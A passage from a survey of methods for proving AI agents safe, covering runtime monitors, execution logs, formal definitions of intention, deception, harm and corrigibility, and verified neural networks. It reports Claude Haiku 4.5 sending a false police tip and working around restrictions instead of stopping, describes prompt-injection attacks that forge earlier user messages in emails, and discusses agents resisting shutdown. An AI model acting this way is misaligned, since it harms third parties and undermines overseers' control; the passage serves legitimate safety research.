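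The certificate proves that some private data w exists for which the translated policy evaluates to 0 for this action. A supplier could confirm that an order complied with the buyer's internal spending rules without reading them. The public part of the certificate would have to include a commitment to those rules. Otherwise, the agent could make up lenient ones. The cryptography adds little for the approved list if the recipient's system can look at the list. The cryptography is more useful when the check involves private records or a long calculation.

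Gabbay's paper is a proposal, and work to turn it into an efficient system continues. Gabbay states that a certificate does not show that the policy was wisely chosen or that the translation into arithmetic is free of bugs. Gabbay says people have to handle the specification gap through governance and risk management, because "it cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone."

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, certify an agent's whole run after the fact. A contract states who authorised the agent, which kinds of action it may take and until when. A gateway signs a decision on each proposed action, and a recorder adds every event to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A validator then accepts the run only if the log is well formed and passes five checks:

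1. The run began with a valid authorisation that nobody had revoked.
2. The gateway allowed every action that had an effect, and the action stayed within what it allowed.
3. No effect followed from an action that the gateway had denied.
4. The log's hashes and signatures are intact.
5. The log matches the saved record of inputs and settings, which is needed to replay the run.

An attacker who gets the validator to accept a run that broke the rules must have forged a signature, found two inputs with the same hash or exploited a failure in the deployment. Signatures and hashes make the first two practically impossible. Rhodes and Kang therefore bound the attacker's chance of success by a negligible amount plus three other probabilities:

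> ε(an effect escaped the log) + ε(an input went undeclared) + ε(the clock ran wrongly)

No theorem guarantees that these three are small. To reduce the first, Rhodes and Kang give only one component the passwords and keys needed to change anything, and require that component to get a receipt from the recorder before it acts. If someone leaks those keys, the agent can act outside the log, and the log will show nothing wrong.

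In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, the checks added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which was 66% of the time for a single trivial action and 4.4% for a batch of fifty. The validator rejected every tampered log in the tests. Rhodes and Kang say this only confirms the mechanism, since the tampered logs had broken hashes or lacked a gateway decision by construction. They place the specification gap in the contract, because a contract that permits harmful actions "yields a PoE-valid harmful execution". They call writing and reviewing contracts an upstream problem.

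McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, builds the monitor into a programming language. Programs in this language cannot directly send an email or open a file. They can only produce a description of the action, which a separate interpreter allows, denies or refers to a person, recording each decision. McCann calls these descriptions "intents", although they state what a program proposes rather than what people want. A finite description of one action is easy to check against a suitable policy, whereas no general method can decide how an arbitrary program will behave.

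McCann reports 454 theorems checked in Rocq. The central ones are that no action takes effect unless the interpreter has allowed it, that every proposal leaves a record, and that the interpreter always reaches a decision. The theorems assume that the virtual machine, the operating system and the code that connects the verified part to them work correctly. Comparing the specification with the running system on random inputs exposed one bug that ordinary tests had missed, in which the two classified permissions differently.

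In a simulation, a refund agent handled 200 requests and proposed 847 actions. The interpreter allowed 423, denied 312 and referred 112 to a person. McCann then replayed the record with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000, and 89 of the denied actions would have been allowed. Such a replay is useful for testing a specification because a manager can review those 89 actions and decide whether they should be allowed. It cannot show what the agent would have proposed under the higher limit.

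McCann's model does not cover whether the policy is correct, and McCann warns that a program can carry out a harmful plan if each step is authorised. For example, an agent could pay a $900 refund as two refunds of $450. A rule that total refunds for one order may not exceed $500 would prevent this, but someone has to think of it. The rule is still a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it if it remembers earlier payments. Rhodes and Kang work for AlphaBitCore and McCann works for Mashin. Both companies have an interest in such systems, but all three papers acknowledge that the policy comes from outside the proof.

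### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, the site marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, also from October 2026, describes a wider set of unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

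Several rules could have prevented the tip, and they differ in what a monitor would have to find out:

| Rule | Would it have stopped the tip? | What the monitor must determine |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet access | Yes | Whether an action opens a connection |
| Read websites but submit nothing | Yes | Whether a request submits data |
| Submit only to approved websites | Yes, unless the police site was approved | The address of the site |
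| Ask a person before submitting anything to a government | Only if the person refused | Which sites belong to governments |
| Submit only claims that the agent found in a source | Yes, if Haiku invented the tip | Which claims a source supports |
| Submit only true claims | Yes | Whether the tip was true |

Only the last rule requires the monitor to know that the tip was false. That is an unreasonable requirement, since the police were collecting tips because they did not know who had committed the murders. The first three rules are safety properties about connections, requests and addresses. A developer could prove that a monitor enforces them, given a complete account of how the agent can reach the internet. "Submit" must be defined as carefully as Schneider's "send", because some websites carry out an action when a visitor opens a link.

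Anthropic responded with the bluntest of these rules and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is sensible for a test, where an agent seldom needs to write to the police. The agent must also be unable to get around the restriction, so an instruction in the prompt is not enough.

The rules help less when an agent has a legitimate reason to use the site. If a witness asks an assistant to report what they saw, the police website has to be on the approved list, and any rule that ignores the content of a submission would also let a false tip through. A person could approve each submission, but they would then have to judge whether it was true. A log like Rhodes and Kang's would not have prevented the tip either. It would have recorded the submission at once, which might have shortened the two months if anyone had been checking the log.

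### Fixed rules and forged contexts

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that fixed rules either let some attacks through or block some legitimate requests, and the witness's assistant illustrates this objection. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act for the attacker. Many defences look for instructions hidden in data, but an email may simply state that the head of department has approved a travel refund. The agent should pay if that is true, but if it is false, paying is what the attacker wants.

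Their proof centers on two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. The action is right in the first and wrong in the second, where an attacker has forged the context. The agent must act with the same probability p in both, so it wrongly refuses in the first with probability 1 − p and wrongly acts in the second with probability p. These probabilities always add up to 1, so making one error rarer makes the other more common.

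Their experiments suggest that such forgeries are easy to produce. They had one AI model write emails to an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revise them over up to 15 rounds. The assistant's user had asked only for a summary, but in 96.7% of 150 scenarios the assistant sent an email it should not have sent, compared with 0.67% with unrevised emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. Stronger models have since appeared, but the proof does not depend on the model's capability.

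The theorem depends on the two situations being indistinguishable, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that it does not prove such a pair always exists. For example, a signature from the head of department or a question to the user can distinguish a real approval from a forged one. They argue, however, that attackers can invent new contexts endlessly, while each check covers only some of them.

Defenders of narrow limits can accept all of this, because a limit can restrict what a successful attack achieves without detecting the attack. Rhodes and Kang make this argument for their own system, which confines a compromised agent to its contract but does not prevent prompt injection. In the experiment with forged emails, the user had asked only for a summary, so a monitor that disabled sending during that task would have stopped every attack, however convincing the email was. Someone or something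 would still have to infer from the request that sending was unnecessary, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that users often delegate in casual and ambiguous language.

Another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian shows the difference between stating a limit and enforcing it. A colleague's email asked the assistant to do an internal task, which its principal had authorised, and to message an outside contact, which the principal had not authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outside contact in 6 of the 100 scenarios, compared with 34 for GPT-5.4 and 65 for GPT-5.2. When the prompt stated that external messages needed the principal's approval, the rate fell to zero for Claude and GPT-5.4, but only to 12% for GPT-5.2. They counted a violation whenever the assistant sent an email to an external address. Never sending such an email is a safety property, so a monitor could have guaranteed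 zero violations for all three models. Legitimate messages to outsiders would then have to wait until the principal had time to approve them.

The objection is right that no such rule is both complete and free of drawbacks, but a company can choose which shortcoming to accept for each kind of action. It can apply strict rules to actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as deleting a database, and accept more risk with internal messages. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also favour combining the two approaches, with the model reasoning about context while a separate layer verifies claims.

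A limit on an agent's actions caps damage more effectively when the damage can be counted. If a monitor stops a refund agent at $5,000 a day, an attacker who fully controls the agent can take at most $5,000 a day through refunds. With a thousand such agents, the total is $5 million a day, so the company also needs a limit on their combined refunds. A list of approved recipients restricts who receives a message, but it doesn't cap the harm in a comparable way. A single false statement to an approved journalist or investor could cost the company far more than $5,000.

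## Formal definitions of intention, deception, harm and corrigibility

A rule against deception would cover the false statement to an investor, but a program can apply that rule only if someone has defined deception exactly. Researchers have proposed exact definitions of deception, intention, harm and *corrigibility*, which is an agent's readiness to accept correction and shutdown. For each property, the main questions are whether people can define it precisely, whether they can check that a given system has it, and whether the definition matches the word's ordinary meaning.

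### A causal model of a car sale

Most of these definitions use *causal models*. A causal model consists of variables and of equations that give each variable's value in terms of others. An *intervention* replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the rest alone. Consider an AI agent that sells used cars:

- C is the car's condition. Nine cars in ten are sound and the tenth is faulty.
- M is what the agent, which knows C, tells the buyer.
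- D is the buyer's decision. The buyer buys if M is "sound" and otherwise walks away.
- L is whether the buyer ends up with a faulty car, which happens if C is "faulty" and D is "buys".

The agent gets 10 for a sale and loses 1 for a false statement, which might bring a complaint. The buyer gains 5 from a sound car and loses 20 on a faulty one. When the car is faulty, the payoffs to the agent and the buyer are:

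| The agent says | Buyer buys | Buyer walks away |
|---|---|---|
| "The car is sound" | 9 and −20 | −1 and 0 |
| "The car is faulty" | 10 and −20 | 0 and 0 |

The buyer buys if the agent says "sound" and declines if it says "faulty", so lying about a faulty car earns the agent 9 and telling the truth earns 0. The agent therefore does best by saying "sound" every time. The buyer still gains 2.5 on average from buying (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5). An intervention that fixes D at "buys" shows what the agent would earn if the buyer bought even after hearing "faulty".

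### Intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple idea. An agent intends an outcome if it would lose its reason for acting once that outcome was guaranteed. An intention in this sense is one of the agent's aims, not the intent of the people who rely on it. Let a be the action, U the agent's utility and Y a set of variables. The agent intends to affect the variables in Y if some alternative action a′ satisfies

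> E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′), with Y fixed at the values that a would give it]

and no smaller part of Y would do. The alternatives come from a *reference set* that the modeller chooses.

For the faulty car, a is the lie and a′ is the truth. With D fixed at "buys", telling the truth earns the agent 10 and lying earns 9, so the agent intended the sale. With L fixed instead, the buyer somehow ends up with a faulty car but still does not buy this one, and telling the truth earns the agent 0. The agent therefore did not intend the buyer's loss, which was a side effect.

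Many people would reject that verdict on a seller who knew about the fault. Part of the disagreement is over which notion of intent applies. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that leads to the same verdict. They explain that it captures *direct* intent. A broader notion, *indirect* intent, also includes side effects that are almost certain.

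The verdict also depends on how the modeller chooses the variables. If a single variable, "the buyer takes this faulty car home", replaces D and L, then fixing that variable's value benefits the agent, so the agent intends the whole event. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same effect in a trolley problem. Someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and so stops before it reaches five others. The person intended the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intended the death too if one variable covers both. They conclude that intention depends on the model, and think a single variable is right when the person cannot imagine one event without the other.

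Changing the reference set has a similar effect. They describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents instead. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3 and pleasing his parents 2, and working costs him 1. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. They suggest taking the reference set from default or socially expected actions, and accept that people may disagree about which set is right.

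The definition of intention gives some wrong answers until the modeller adds a variable. For example, a student studies, at a cost of 1, to get good grades worth 10, which lead to a job also worth 10. Under the definition, the student does not intend to get the job, because guaranteeing the grades alone would make studying pointless. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the expected answer by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment. This is reasonable, but it means choosing the model to fit the desired answer.

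Ward and colleagues fix another problem in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. Once the variables an agent intends to affect are identified, the agent is taken to intend the best value it considers possible for them. Suppose a recommender system earns reward while a user watches, and earns most when the user falls asleep with the app running. Under this definition, the system intends the user to watch only by falling asleep, even though it cannot influence whether the user does so. Ward and colleagues instead compare whole policies and identify the circumstances in which the agent intends an outcome. They prove that an agent intends only outcomes that its decision causes, according to its own model of the world.

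In the car example, always saying "sound" earns 9.9 per car on average, and an honest policy earns 9. If faulty cars were certain to sell, the honest policy would earn 10. Relative to honesty, the agent therefore intends the sales of faulty cars but not of sound ones, which an honest agent would have sold anyway.

### Reading intentions from behaviour

Applying these definitions requires knowing the agent's utilities and its model of the world, which nobody can read directly off a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a definition that uses only behaviour, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

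The behavioural test has been applied to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course, so it passes the test for intending to get the coin.

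Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the definition, this change meant that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. In another exchange, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

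These are individual exchanges, not rates over many trials, and one of them shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so the definition implies that it intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations, which behaviour alone cannot distinguish. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the conclusion about its intent is wrong. Or it may have recognised them all along and weighed helpfulness against harmlessness differently after the extra sentence, in which case the conclusion may be right.

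The extra sentence is a poor substitute for an intervention because it only claims that the outcome is guaranteed, and it also brings in other information. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough for the theorem to hold approximately, and cite a result by Richens and Everitt that a nearly optimal agent must contain a nearly correct causal model. That result helps only to the extent that the network is nearly optimal across the relevant interventions, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far this is true of language models. A certificate would also need evidence that the network's causal model uses the same variables as the observer's.

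### Deception

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward and three colleagues built a definition of deception from intention and belief. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

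Belief is also defined by behaviour here. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false.

Let φ be "the car is sound", and suppose the car is faulty. The buyer buys the car, as they would have if they had seen that it was sound, but would have walked away if they had seen the fault. The buyer therefore falsely believes φ. The agent intentionally caused the purchase. It says "sound" whatever it observes, so it does not believe φ. All three conditions hold, so the agent deceived the buyer.

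This definition improves on a rule that every message must be true because it also covers remarks that are true but misleading. For example, saying "We have had no complaints" about a brand-new product satisfies the definition if the remark produces a false belief and a purchase.

Now suppose that the agent could have said nothing about the car's condition, and that the buyer would still have bought it, but for 4 less. Silence would have earned the agent 6. If the modeller makes silence the only reference action, guaranteeing the sale does not make silence as good as the lie, since 6 is less than 9. The agent intended to get the higher price. The first condition therefore fails, and under the definition there is no deception, although the agent told the same lie to the same buyer. If D includes the agreed price as well as the purchase, the first condition holds again.

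The behavioural notion of belief also differs from the ordinary one. A buyer who wants the car for parts and would take it in any condition has no belief about whether it is sound, so the agent cannot deceive them about that. The agent does not believe that a sound car is sound, even after inspecting it, because it would call the car sound either way. A modeller could fix both cases by adding decisions that depend on the car's condition, such as whether to insure it, but would have to think of those decisions.

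Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into an algorithm and used it in training. In their first game, a player who is strong with probability 0.9 chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent wants to attack only the weak. The best policy is always to defend, which deceives the opponent whenever the player is weak. In the second game, a player sends a signal about a hidden number and sometimes profits from signalling the wrong one. They compared three ways of training the player:

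| Training | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Ignore the player's influence on the other's decision | Honest, and as good as honesty allows | Honest, but learned nothing useful |
| Reject any policy that the algorithm finds deceptive | Honest, and as good as honesty allows | Honest, and as good as honesty allows |

The algorithm checks every possible setting of the game, so its result is exact within these games. But each game lasts one step, the other player's policy is fixed, and training must start from a policy already known to be honest. Sahbane and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and expect exhaustive checking to become impractical for realistic problems.

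Other researchers use looser definitions that do not require intention, which makes them easier to apply to a language model. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A later survey, also titled *AI Deception* (2025), draws on research on animal signalling and describes systems that induce false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit themselves. But the first definition may not cover a single lie to one buyer, because it isn't clearly systematic, and the second would not cover a lie told purely for the buyer's benefit. Anyone certifying that a system "does not deceive" would therefore have to state which definition they had used.

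### Harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way 80% survive, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived without it.

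To capture this preference, Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*, here no treatment. If action a led to outcome y, the harm is

> h = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes y\* that the default action could have had for the same patient. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm of treatment 1 is 0. For treatment 2 it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the chance that a patient who would have recovered untreated dies of the treatment. The corresponding expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that simply maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them.

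They propose subtracting λh from the agent's utility, where h is harm and λ sets how strongly the agent avoids it. In a model fitted to trial data for the drug aripiprazole, a slightly lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the treatment effect by only 2%. They also prove that no objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes can fully replace this penalty. If the user cares enough about outcomes, then for any such objective, some change in how outcomes arise will lead the agent to do needless harm, even after retraining.

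The formula is precise but hard to check, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The two treatments look identical in a trial that records only deaths, so the difference in harm between them comes from the causal model. Without a full model, Richens and colleagues can still calculate upper limits on the harm.

The harm also depends on the default. If the car agent's default is to disclose the fault, the buyer would have lost nothing and the harm is 20. If the default is to say nothing, the buyer would have bought the car for 4 less and lost 16, so the harm is 4.

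Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that an agent that takes the default action can never do harm under this formula. If a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient suffers a rare and severe allergic reaction, the doctor has harmed the patient, although following the guidelines is the obvious default. Their own definition uses a default *utility* d instead. An action harms someone if:

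1. The outcome's utility is below d.
2. Taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse. "Caused" is also defined technically, to handle cases of pre-emption. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. He would have died without the heart attack too, so simply comparing what happens with and without it would show no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Under that assumption, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

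The definition of harm still needs a default. A customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, whose default includes a tip, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects one. The buyer of the faulty car was harmed if the default is no purchase. At a salvage auction where every buyer expects a wreck, someone could set the default d at −20, and the buyer would not be harmed.

The choice of variables also matters. In another of their examples, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver, Bob. If the only alternative in the model is to do nothing, the car harmed Bob, but not strictly. If the model also includes warning Bob, who says he would have steered clear, the car strictly harmed him. The manufacturer had limited the car to swerving or doing nothing.

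Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as a strength because it shows exactly where the manufacturer and Bob disagree. That is useful in a court, which can hear both sides. But a proof that a car never causes harm needs one model and one default, and the company seeking the certificate has an interest in which ones are chosen.

In a later version of their paper, Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful and is impractical except for simple models. It cannot be used for their drug example, in which doses and outcomes vary continuously. Beckers and colleagues expect the models that arise in practice to be small enough that every possibility can be checked.

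### Corrigibility

Corrigibility looks easier to specify, because it concerns how an agent responds to control and not whether its actions are good. Soares and colleagues set out five requirements in 2015. As Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases them, the agent must:

1. shut down when asked
2. not prevent people from pressing its shutdown button
3. not try to get the button pressed
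4. make sure that any agents it creates also accept shutdown
5. otherwise pursue its task as usual.

The fifth requirement conflicts with the others, because an agent that is switched off usually can't finish its task. Elliott Thornley formalized this conflict in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the assumptions, including that the agent has transitive preferences and plans by reasoning backwards from the end. Under these assumptions, an agent will prevent shutdown if it expects to do more good by staying on, and will cause it if it expects to do better switched off.

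Thornley's proposed solution is *incomplete preferences*. The agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Suppose it prefers four coins to three if it stops at noon, but has no preference between stopping at noon with three coins and running until evening with five. If it were indifferent between the last two, one more coin at noon would make it prefer stopping then, giving it a reason to bring its shutdown forward. Because it lacks a preference instead, the extra coin does not create one, and the agent has no reason to give up anything for an earlier or later shutdown. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on related principles in small grid worlds. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also discusses the criticism that such methods reduce performance.

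*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked against each other. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lesser good makes up for the loss of a greater one.

Nayebi gives the agent five separate utilities, which in order of priority reward it for waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch working, sending only true messages, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a certain class, in which the agent can, for example, overwrite its own rewards. The five utilities avoid this problem because their weights differ enough that a lower priority can never outweigh the first.

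In the simplest case, where task utility lies between −1 and 1 and any irreversible step incurs the full penalty, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An agent that acts without approval loses 14 on the first utility, which drops from +7 to −7. It could gain at most 13 (8 on truthfulness, 3 on caution and 2 on the task), so it always waits for approval.

Each part of this result is narrower than its name:

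- The agent asks permission before every action, which would make it slow and its supervisor very busy.
- In the version with many rounds, the rules of the game stop the agent whenever either side chooses "off". The theorem assumes that the shutdown command works.
- "True" means literally true, so "We have had no complaints" would get full marks.

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent. An agent can accept every correction and still do damage if nobody corrects it. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi uses conditions from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), one of which is that the supervisor switches the agent off whenever its action is expected to be worse than stopping. Garber and colleagues, whose *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) Nayebi adapts, warn that a payoff function may not represent everything the person wants.

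Another of Nayebi's theorems covers many rounds and utilities that a network has learned imperfectly, but its conditions are very demanding. One of them requires a safety margin, which cannot exceed the fourth weight, to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. The first four weights add up to more than four times the fourth, so the condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which means γ < 1/9. An agent that discounts so steeply hardly plans ahead. Widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, as Nayebi suggests, cannot help, because the sum always stays above four times the fourth weight. The guarantee of net benefit over many rounds also requires the worst expected task utility to equal the highest possible one exactly. A better proof might relax these conditions,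 but the present one gives no assurance about an agent that works for hours towards a goal.

No method can decide for every agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Given any program P, someone could build an agent that violates corrigibility if and only if P eventually halts, so such a method would also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. Proofs about particular agents, such as the email agent behind its monitor, are still possible.

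Nayebi states that, for a limited number of steps, a fast randomised procedure can decide whether the chance of a violation is exactly zero, and that a zero-knowledge proof can establish this without revealing the weights. This seems too strong, because sampling can show that violations are rare but not that they never happen. For example, an agent could draw a random 200-bit number and misbehave only if the number solves a certain puzzle. Test runs would practically never expose the misbehaviour, and deciding whether a solution exists can be as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check.

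Holtman (2019) proved in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* that adding a safety layer makes an agent corrigible in a large set of "non-hostile universes", but warned that hostile universes may contain forces strong enough to break it.

Researchers can test the first requirement on language models without knowing the models' utilities. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method that inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recorded conversation where an agent is working on a task, then records whether the agent stops, postpones or refuses. The agent can also ask to have the request checked for the trusted operator's digital signature. Because the test measures only what the agent does at that point, it does not show whether the agent would quietly disable the switch beforehand, which the second requirement prohibits.

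Conitzer (2026) drops the third requirement altogether. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, the AI's goal is to be shut down, and the button lies outside a sandbox. An AI that becomes able to break out will press it, which warns the developers before anyone builds something more dangerous. An informal theorem concludes that nobody will ever create an AI with dangerous capabilities, provided that:

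- its designers have anticipated every dangerous capability
- capabilities do not jump too far at once
- the AI really does press the button when it can
- people then stop building stronger AI.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that no engineer can supply the last of these and argues that regulators should rely on permissions and external controls that work without the agent's cooperation.

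## Proposals to prove an AI system safe in a model of the world

Proving a property that concerns only a neural network's inputs and outputs doesn't require the network's cooperation or a theory of its aims. Researchers have produced such proofs for networks that advise aircraft, and some hope to do something similar for AI systems that act in the world. They would describe the relevant part of the world mathematically, define what is acceptable there, and prove that the system stays within those limits.

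### Neural networks that keep aircraft apart

ACAS Xu tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, a lot of memory for certified aircraft electronics. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still misbehave on inputs nobody has simulated. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore tried to prove properties of the networks for whole ranges of inputs.

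Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft, the direction θ in which it lies, its relative heading ψ, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network gives a score to each of five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the lowest score wins. One of the properties concerns an aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching:

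> If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, and the speeds are at least 980 (own) and 960 (other) feet per second, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

The angles are in radians, so a ψ close to π means the two aircraft are flying in opposite directions. Safe behaviour can be written as inequalities here, without defining "harm", because a few measurements describe the encounter, there are only five possible answers, and people already know which answers are wrong in many situations.

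Each of a network's 300 internal nodes computes a weighted sum x and outputs max(0, x). If the set of nodes that output zero is fixed, the network becomes a linear function, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input violates the property. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets. Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built, lets a candidate solution break the max rule temporarily and repairs the violations one at a time. It considers a node's two cases, outputting zero or outputting x, separately only when repairs to that node keep failing, and most nodes never reach that point. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the range.

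Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Six held on every network tested, including the one above, which was tested on 42 networks. Proving a seventh on 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing, and the search ran out of time on the other four networks and on an eighth property. A ninth failed because one network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

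The tenth property was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score for a distant and much slower aircraft. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. People then decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the proof attempt had exposed a mistake in the specification. As Smith described, people adjust the program or the specification until the two agree.

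The theorems take the five numbers that the network receives as given. If a sensor misjudges the distance, the network may give advice that suits the measured distance but not the real one. The theorems also do not show that aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested checking this by combining their method with another team's collision analysis. Their tool also used rounded arithmetic, which could in principle hide a violation, and they left a fully sound version for future work.

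### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes including the missing physical part in the proof. This position paper has seventeen authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, as well as Halpern and one of the developers of Reluplex. They argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to demonstrate safety with numbers, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do, and that testing alone cannot supply those numbers. They draw a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. A better theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

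A "guaranteed safe" system has three components in addition to the AI itself:

- A *world model* predicts how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, that anyone can check.

In a simple case, the verifier establishes a statement of this form for a set W of world models, a specification S and a small number δ:

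> For every world model w in W, the probability that the system violates S is at most δ.

The set W is there because people can assign probabilities to some uncertain events, such as the failure of a sensor, but not to others. Where they have no basis for assigning probabilities, the verifier has to cover every possibility they have not ruled out. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour, since an accurate and readable model of a person may be impossible to build.

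Suppose a household robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and needs at most half a second to notice someone and stop. People in the house can move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction. In half a second the robot covers at most 0.5 metres and a person at most 1.5, so a robot that brakes whenever anyone comes within 2 metres will have stopped by the time they can touch it. The proof does not depend on why people move. In a small kitchen, though, the robot would stand still most of the time, and the specification does not cover someone tripping over it.

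Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Weakest | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything that people might want in every context |
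| Verifier | No numerical guarantee | Automated attacks that use the system's internal states | A proof short enough for people to read |

The proof about the email agent's approved list holds whatever messages arrive, so its world model is close to the strongest type. Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect most systems to reach the top of all three scales, and they consider a sound bound on the probability of failure a strong guarantee.

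The verifier can check each output before it takes effect instead of analysing the network that produced it. It then works like one of Schneider's monitors, but with a model of what the output will cause. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a second monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens. If the two diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over, because some systems, such as a car on a motorway, cannot safely switch themselves off.

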